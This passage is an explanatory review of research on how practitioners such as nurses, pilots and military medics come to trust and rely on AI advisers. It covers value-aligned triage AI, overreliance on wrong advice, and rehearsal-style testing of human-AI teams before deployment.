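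The manager could also begin with the lung and breast radiologists who responded so differently to AI in the same hospital. They are medical staff responding to a machine's warnings under time pressure, which is closer to the ward nurse's position than anything in a signalling centre. The manager would then focus on workload instead of teaching.

### From fixed automation to AI agents

The rail software and Auto-GCAS each do one job in a limited setting. An AI agent may write code and then search a company's records, and it can take many steps before anyone checks its work. Findings from the older systems should apply to agents to the extent that the mechanisms behind them do not depend on a narrow task or stable behaviour.

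The gap between trust and reliance probably holds across domains, because people can use any technology they distrust if they have no alternative. Balayn and colleagues found organisations and individuals in the language-model business who relied on products, suppliers or employers without trusting them. Trust borrowed from other people probably carries over too, since someone new to an agent has even less evidence to go on than a pilot new to Auto-GCAS.

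What people learn about a system's weaknesses is less likely to carry over, because updates can make it out of date and experience with one task may be a poor guide to another. Some developers in the supply-chain study said they continuously distrusted their own language-model services because any update could make the services worse. An AI researcher in the same study said some product managers and customers did not realise how often the parts of these services changed, and so did not adjust their trust.

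People can also ask an agent to explain itself, which signallers could not do with the route-setting software. Participants in the four-profession study spoke more favourably of chatbots than of tools that give a single recommendation, partly because a conversation resembles consulting a colleague. Asking for explanations might help users understand an agent faster, but it might also give them a false sense of understanding, because a language model can produce a convincing explanation that does not match what caused its output.

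Researchers could test whether the learning mechanism applies to agents with a method like the one for the nurses. They would give the same tasks to programmers with a year's experience of a coding agent and to equally skilled programmers new to it, and ask both groups to predict which tasks the agent would get wrong. If the experienced users predicted no better, the signallers' way of learning would not apply to that agent. If they predicted better, the researchers could repeat the test the week after an update to see how much of the advantage remained.

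## How can field findings be tested and used before an AI system is deployed?

The tests suggested for nurses and programmers require a system that people already use. By then the supplier has settled most of the design, and a hospital that dislikes the results may have signed a long contract. Researchers can test a field finding earlier, while the design is still easy to change, by combining methods. They can develop an idea from interviews or observation, test it with a survey or experiment, and then run a trial at work to see whether the result holds.

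### From a complaint to an experiment

For MITRE's ELATE list, Dorton and Stanley turned a complaint about losing access to the raw data into questions for developers. A researcher could also draw a hypothesis from the complaint and test in stages whether analysts who can see the raw data catch more of what the AI misses.

| Stage | Question | Result that would count against the idea |
|---|---|---|
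| Interviews | What did users do with the raw data? | They never looked at it |
| Survey | How many analysts check raw data, and in which tools? | Hardly anyone does, so the problem is rare |
| Experiment | Do analysts catch more misses if chance decides that they see the raw data? | Both groups catch the same number |
| Trial at work | Do they catch more on a normal shift? | They are too busy to open it |

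A negative result still needs interpreting. A survey can show that a complaint is rare, but the few people who make it may be right. Analysts in the trial may never open the raw data because it takes four clicks, in which case the problem may be the display rather than the hypothesis. A few more interviews would be the quickest way to find out.

Practitioners can't recall incidents with a system that doesn't exist yet, but researchers can study the work it will change. *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making* examines how police call handlers deal with emergency calls. Its findings challenge assumptions about what new technology would do for the call handlers.

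In the user research for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, 2025), physicians helped identify what a display for treating trauma patients should show. Thirty-five medical providers then took part in an online experiment. They were sharply divided over whether the AI should recommend treatments, a split that an average rating could have hidden. Timing was also a problem, because delaying a recommendation to gather more information may make it more accurate but too late to help.

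### Medics and machines with the same priorities

Two experienced medics may disagree about which casualty to treat first without either being wrong, so researchers cannot simply score an AI's choice as correct or incorrect. In *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, Summerville and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust an AI more when it weighs such decisions as they would. The study was part of In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

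The programme describes a medic's priorities as a set of attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents a dataset of triage scenarios for testing whether an AI can adopt them. Its attributes came from earlier literature and from interviews with triage experts that used cognitive task analysis, a family of methods that includes the critical decision method. *ALIGN* (2025) lists six attributes in that dataset: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. Moral desert is the extent to which a casualty's conduct should affect their priority. In one scenario, a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. An unadjusted AI treats the thief first, while one set to high moral desert treats the other person first.

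Summerville and colleagues' first study used six attributes in a mass-casualty scenario. Participants put more trust in decision-makers whose attributes were closer to their own. The second study made the medical details more realistic and added two types of AI. Closer alignment again predicted more trust, as well as more willingness to use the AI.

Summerville also worked on a later evaluation with 64 military medical staff, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues report in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the AI matched people on one attribute and 0.23 when it matched them on several. Alignment therefore accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust.

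The effect on choices looks larger. When participants had to delegate to either an aligned AI or an unadjusted one, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time. A one-unit increase in alignment multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.75. A small preference can decide many choices when people must pick one of two options and have little else to go on.

McVay and colleagues also made alignment easier to notice by showing each participant the most and least closely matched of the available AIs. Products on sale would probably differ less, which would weaken the correlation.

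The evaluation also compared participants' written answers about their priorities with their behaviour in a less constrained virtual-reality emergency. The answers predicted whom they treated and evacuated first. This is better evidence than the written answers alone, although no lives were at stake in the simulation.

### A null result and a new way of scoring

The same DARPA programme also produced less tidy results. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) defined three attributes with a retired military surgeon and tried them out on ten people. They later kept only one, how much a medic prioritises survivors' quality of life, and added another, how much the medic prioritises the number of lives saved.

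They described each person by the spread of their choices as well as the average. A medic who always takes the middle course and one who swings between extremes can have the same average, but an AI that imitates one would be a poor match for the other. To compare a person with an AI, the team used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

P is the distribution of the person's choices, Q is the distribution of the AI's choices, and M is the average of the two. KL(P‖M) measures how poorly M describes P. It is the sum, over all options, of each option's probability under P times log₂(P/M) for that option. The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no options in common.

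Suppose a medic chooses the option that saves more lives in 80 percent of cases. An AI that chooses it in 60 percent of cases has a divergence of about 0.03 from the medic, while one that chooses it in 20 percent has a divergence of about 0.28.

In the first full test, 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics rated decision-makers without knowing whether they were human. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. If the true correlation was 0.22 and each participant gave one rating, a study of 32 people would detect it less than a quarter of the time, and a study would need 160 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The participants gave several ratings each, which raised the chance of detection, but the null result is only weak evidence that alignment has no effect.

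Cohn and colleagues blamed the study's design. Participants answered about 12 questions per attribute, although preliminary work suggested an accurate profile needed 30 to 50, and the scenarios often left them unsure how to apply their priorities. The team added a score for the severity of each casualty's injuries, cut the scenarios to six questions, and tried again. This time alignment predicted trust for the number of lives saved, but not for quality of life.

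The researchers then reanalysed the same data after changing how they scored the attributes, using the answers of a larger group as a reference. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust for both attributes. The change was reasonable because experts' fixed scores might not reflect how people make such trade-offs. But revising the measure after a disappointing result gave the researchers a second chance to get a positive one. A fairer test would use the new scoring method from the start with a new group of medics.

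British trials could help. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes trials with medics at two military sites in October 2025. The trials covered four attributes, including quality of life and the number of lives saved, but the results had not yet been analysed. Kitware, which helped to develop the AI in the US programme, claims in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the programme's first phase demonstrated that alignment increases trust and delegation. This claim fits Summerville and colleagues' results but is too confident for the programme as a whole, given the earlier null result.

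The British medics learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI. Hiding this is a good way to isolate the effect of the decisions, because it keeps opinions about machines from affecting the ratings. But it doesn't show whether medics would trust the adviser as much if they knew it was software.

More trust is also not necessarily better. One attribute in McVay and colleagues' evaluation is how strongly a medic favours casualties from their own unit. An AI that matches this preference might win the medic's trust, but a wounded soldier from another unit might wait longer for treatment as a result.

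### The same question with 263 civilians

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, ran a pilot study for the same programme with civilians who had no medical training, to see how trust forms without expertise. They recruited 218 participants through Reddit and 45 through Amazon's crowdwork site MTurk.

Participants made choices in triage scenarios, then saw a synthetic decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. Some could read an explanation of that choice straight away, some had to press a button for it, and the rest got none. They rated their trust on a five-point scale.

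When a decision-maker agreed with a participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. For example, if half of the participants would give a rating of at least 4 to a decision-maker who disagreed with them, about 65 percent would give it to one who agreed. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.15 in the Reddit group and 0.22 in the MTurk group, similar to the figures for military medical staff.

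Despite this similarity, testing only civilians to save money could mislead a developer. A civilian who cannot judge the medicine has little to go on except whether the AI agrees, while a medic can also notice that the AI has misread a wound or ignored a shortage of blood. The two groups could therefore show similar correlations in a simplified scenario but respond very differently to an AI that makes a clinical mistake.

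Smith and colleagues' estimates do not support their other conclusion, that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the AI. Compared with giving no explanation, showing one multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.5 when the participant and the AI disagreed and by about 1.1 when they agreed, and this difference could easily be due to chance. Even the overall drop in trust without an explanation was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.10).

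The pilot study helps researchers decide what to test next. They could interview medics who had just disagreed with an AI to learn what they wanted explained, then provide that explanation in the next experiment instead of a generic justification.

### Lay users in the laboratory, pilots in interviews

Zhang's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, combines experiments on lay users with qualitative studies of pilots. The experiments used simple tasks with known answers, so Zhang could count how often people accepted wrong advice. People accepted it more often when decisions were difficult and after they had used the AI repeatedly. Explanations showing which features had influenced the AI reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. This may be because people can spot a bad explanation only when they already know roughly what the answer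 should be.

The research on pilots was about diversions, in which a crew has to land somewhere other than planned. These decisions can go badly wrong, as on Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378. Its landing gear failed to retract fully, so it burned more fuel than usual. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because it suited the airline better, and crash-landed short of the runway.

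Zhang, Storath and colleagues, in *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), showed professional pilots two clickable mock-ups of a system to help them decide where to divert a flight. In the scenario, a passenger was having a heart attack. One mock-up ranked airports by criteria the pilot had chosen, such as flying time and distance to a hospital. The other highlighted information the pilot should know about, without recommending an airport.

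The pilots said they would not trust such a tool blindly, but they also rejected the idea of stopping in the middle of an emergency to work out how far to trust it. Zhang and colleagues explain this apparent contradiction through appropriation, in which people fit a tool into their own way of working. A pilot who has used the tool to follow the weather and fuel throughout the flight has already done much of the thinking, and so has less need to judge a sudden recommendation.

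*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument. It distinguishes making a choice from choosing how to make it, and treats delegating to an AI as one strategy alongside others such as rules, routines and small steps. Many airlines already give pilots a decision routine. A common one, FOR-DEC, covers facts, options, risks and benefits, then decision, execution and a check. An experiment that only lets people accept or reject advice tests delegation but leaves out the rest of the routine.

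Zhang's two lines of research both indicate that a finished recommendation is weak support, because it depends on the user noticing when it is wrong, and that explaining the AI's workings is not enough. Zhang proposes that AI support the whole process, explain how its output fits the pilot's goals, and give recommendations only towards the end.

Lay users in experiments often accepted bad advice, while pilots said they would stay sceptical. Pilots may be more careful, but this comparison cannot establish that, because the two groups considered different tasks, and the experiments recorded what lay users did while the pilots described what they would do. A better comparison would put pilots in a simulator with a tool that is usually right, then have it recommend a bad airport late in the session, during a difficult diversion. If pilots accepted that recommendation as often as lay users accept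 bad advice on hard tasks, their stated scepticism would offer little protection.

### A rehearsal before release

In *Four Aspirations for Evaluating AI-Infused Technologies*, Morey, Jalaeian and colleagues (2026) review 11 choices that researchers face when testing such systems. They draw on naturalistic decision-making and on cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and machines as a single working system. In their view, evaluations should be integrated, naturalistic, grounded and pattern-centred. In practice, this means testing in a relevant environment, with people who have relevant expertise, on problems that represent the real difficulties of the job.

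The group also has a method, Joint Activity Testing, for testing people and AI together. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports that Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods began developing it in 2020 because they saw a gap in how medicine and defence prepare to deploy AI. Measuring a model's accuracy alone is a poor substitute, since a nurse may catch the model's errors or be misled by them.

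The hospital planning to install an alert system could hold a rehearsal with nurses from the wards that will use it, including some temporary staff. The nurses would look after several simulated patients at once, with the usual monitors and interruptions. The team would take the cases from past records and include some that the AI gets wrong. Each nurse would work through some cases with the AI and comparable ones without it, in random order. Afterwards, the interviewer would go back over one or two decisions with each nurse while the memory is fresh.

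Tests also need to show the AI's advice at the point when practitioners would receive it at work. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) points out that clinicians in a standard evaluation may take seriously advice that they wouldn't need on the ward, for example because it arrives after they have entered an order.

The analysis should look for patterns as well as averages. Suppose the rehearsal has 100 cases, and the AI is right in 90 of them:

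| | Nurses alone | Nurses with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI is right (90 cases) | 72 | 86 |
| Correct when the AI is wrong (10 cases) | 8 | 3 |
| Total correct | 80 | 89 |

The total has improved by nine, but nurses now miss seven of the ten patients the AI gets wrong, up from two. If those patients tend to be the sickest, the hospital should not install the system in this form. Neither the AI's accuracy alone nor a questionnaire about trust would have revealed this problem.

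The main cost is practitioners' time. Forty nurses for half a day each come to about 160 hours, and the hospital also has to cover their shifts, build the cases, and pay clinicians to agree on the right answers. By comparison, the online experiments described earlier paid volunteers $4.50 each. A team can save money by running the cheapest tests first, starting with mock-ups like Zhang's and a meeting in which staff imagine that the system has failed and work out why, so that fewer obvious faults remain by the full rehearsal.

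Shortening a test can also make it less realistic. If the AI is wrong once in 100 cases at work, a test with the same error rate would need 1,000 cases to include ten errors. A shorter test with more frequent errors may make nurses more alert, so they catch mistakes that they would miss after a month of good advice. Researchers could give some nurses a long run of correct advice before the first error, but even a long simulated shift can't closely reproduce a month of use.

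A rehearsal also cannot rule out rare failures. If nothing goes wrong in 300 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At 20,000 alerts a year, that would mean 200 failures.

Long-term use is even harder to simulate. F-16 pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS rose over three years, a change that nobody could have predicted from a single session. Zhang found that overreliance increased with repeated use, which suggests that first-day results may be too optimistic. Smith and colleagues call for experiments in realistic high-pressure settings and for longer studies that follow users after the AI makes mistakes.

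The hospital could therefore release the system on a few wards first and hold back some of the rehearsal cases. Six months later, and after any major update, the same nurses would work through held-back cases similar in difficulty to the ones they had already seen. If they caught fewer of the AI's errors than before release, the hospital would have reason to change the system or the training before extending the system to other wards, even if the nurses said they trusted it more.
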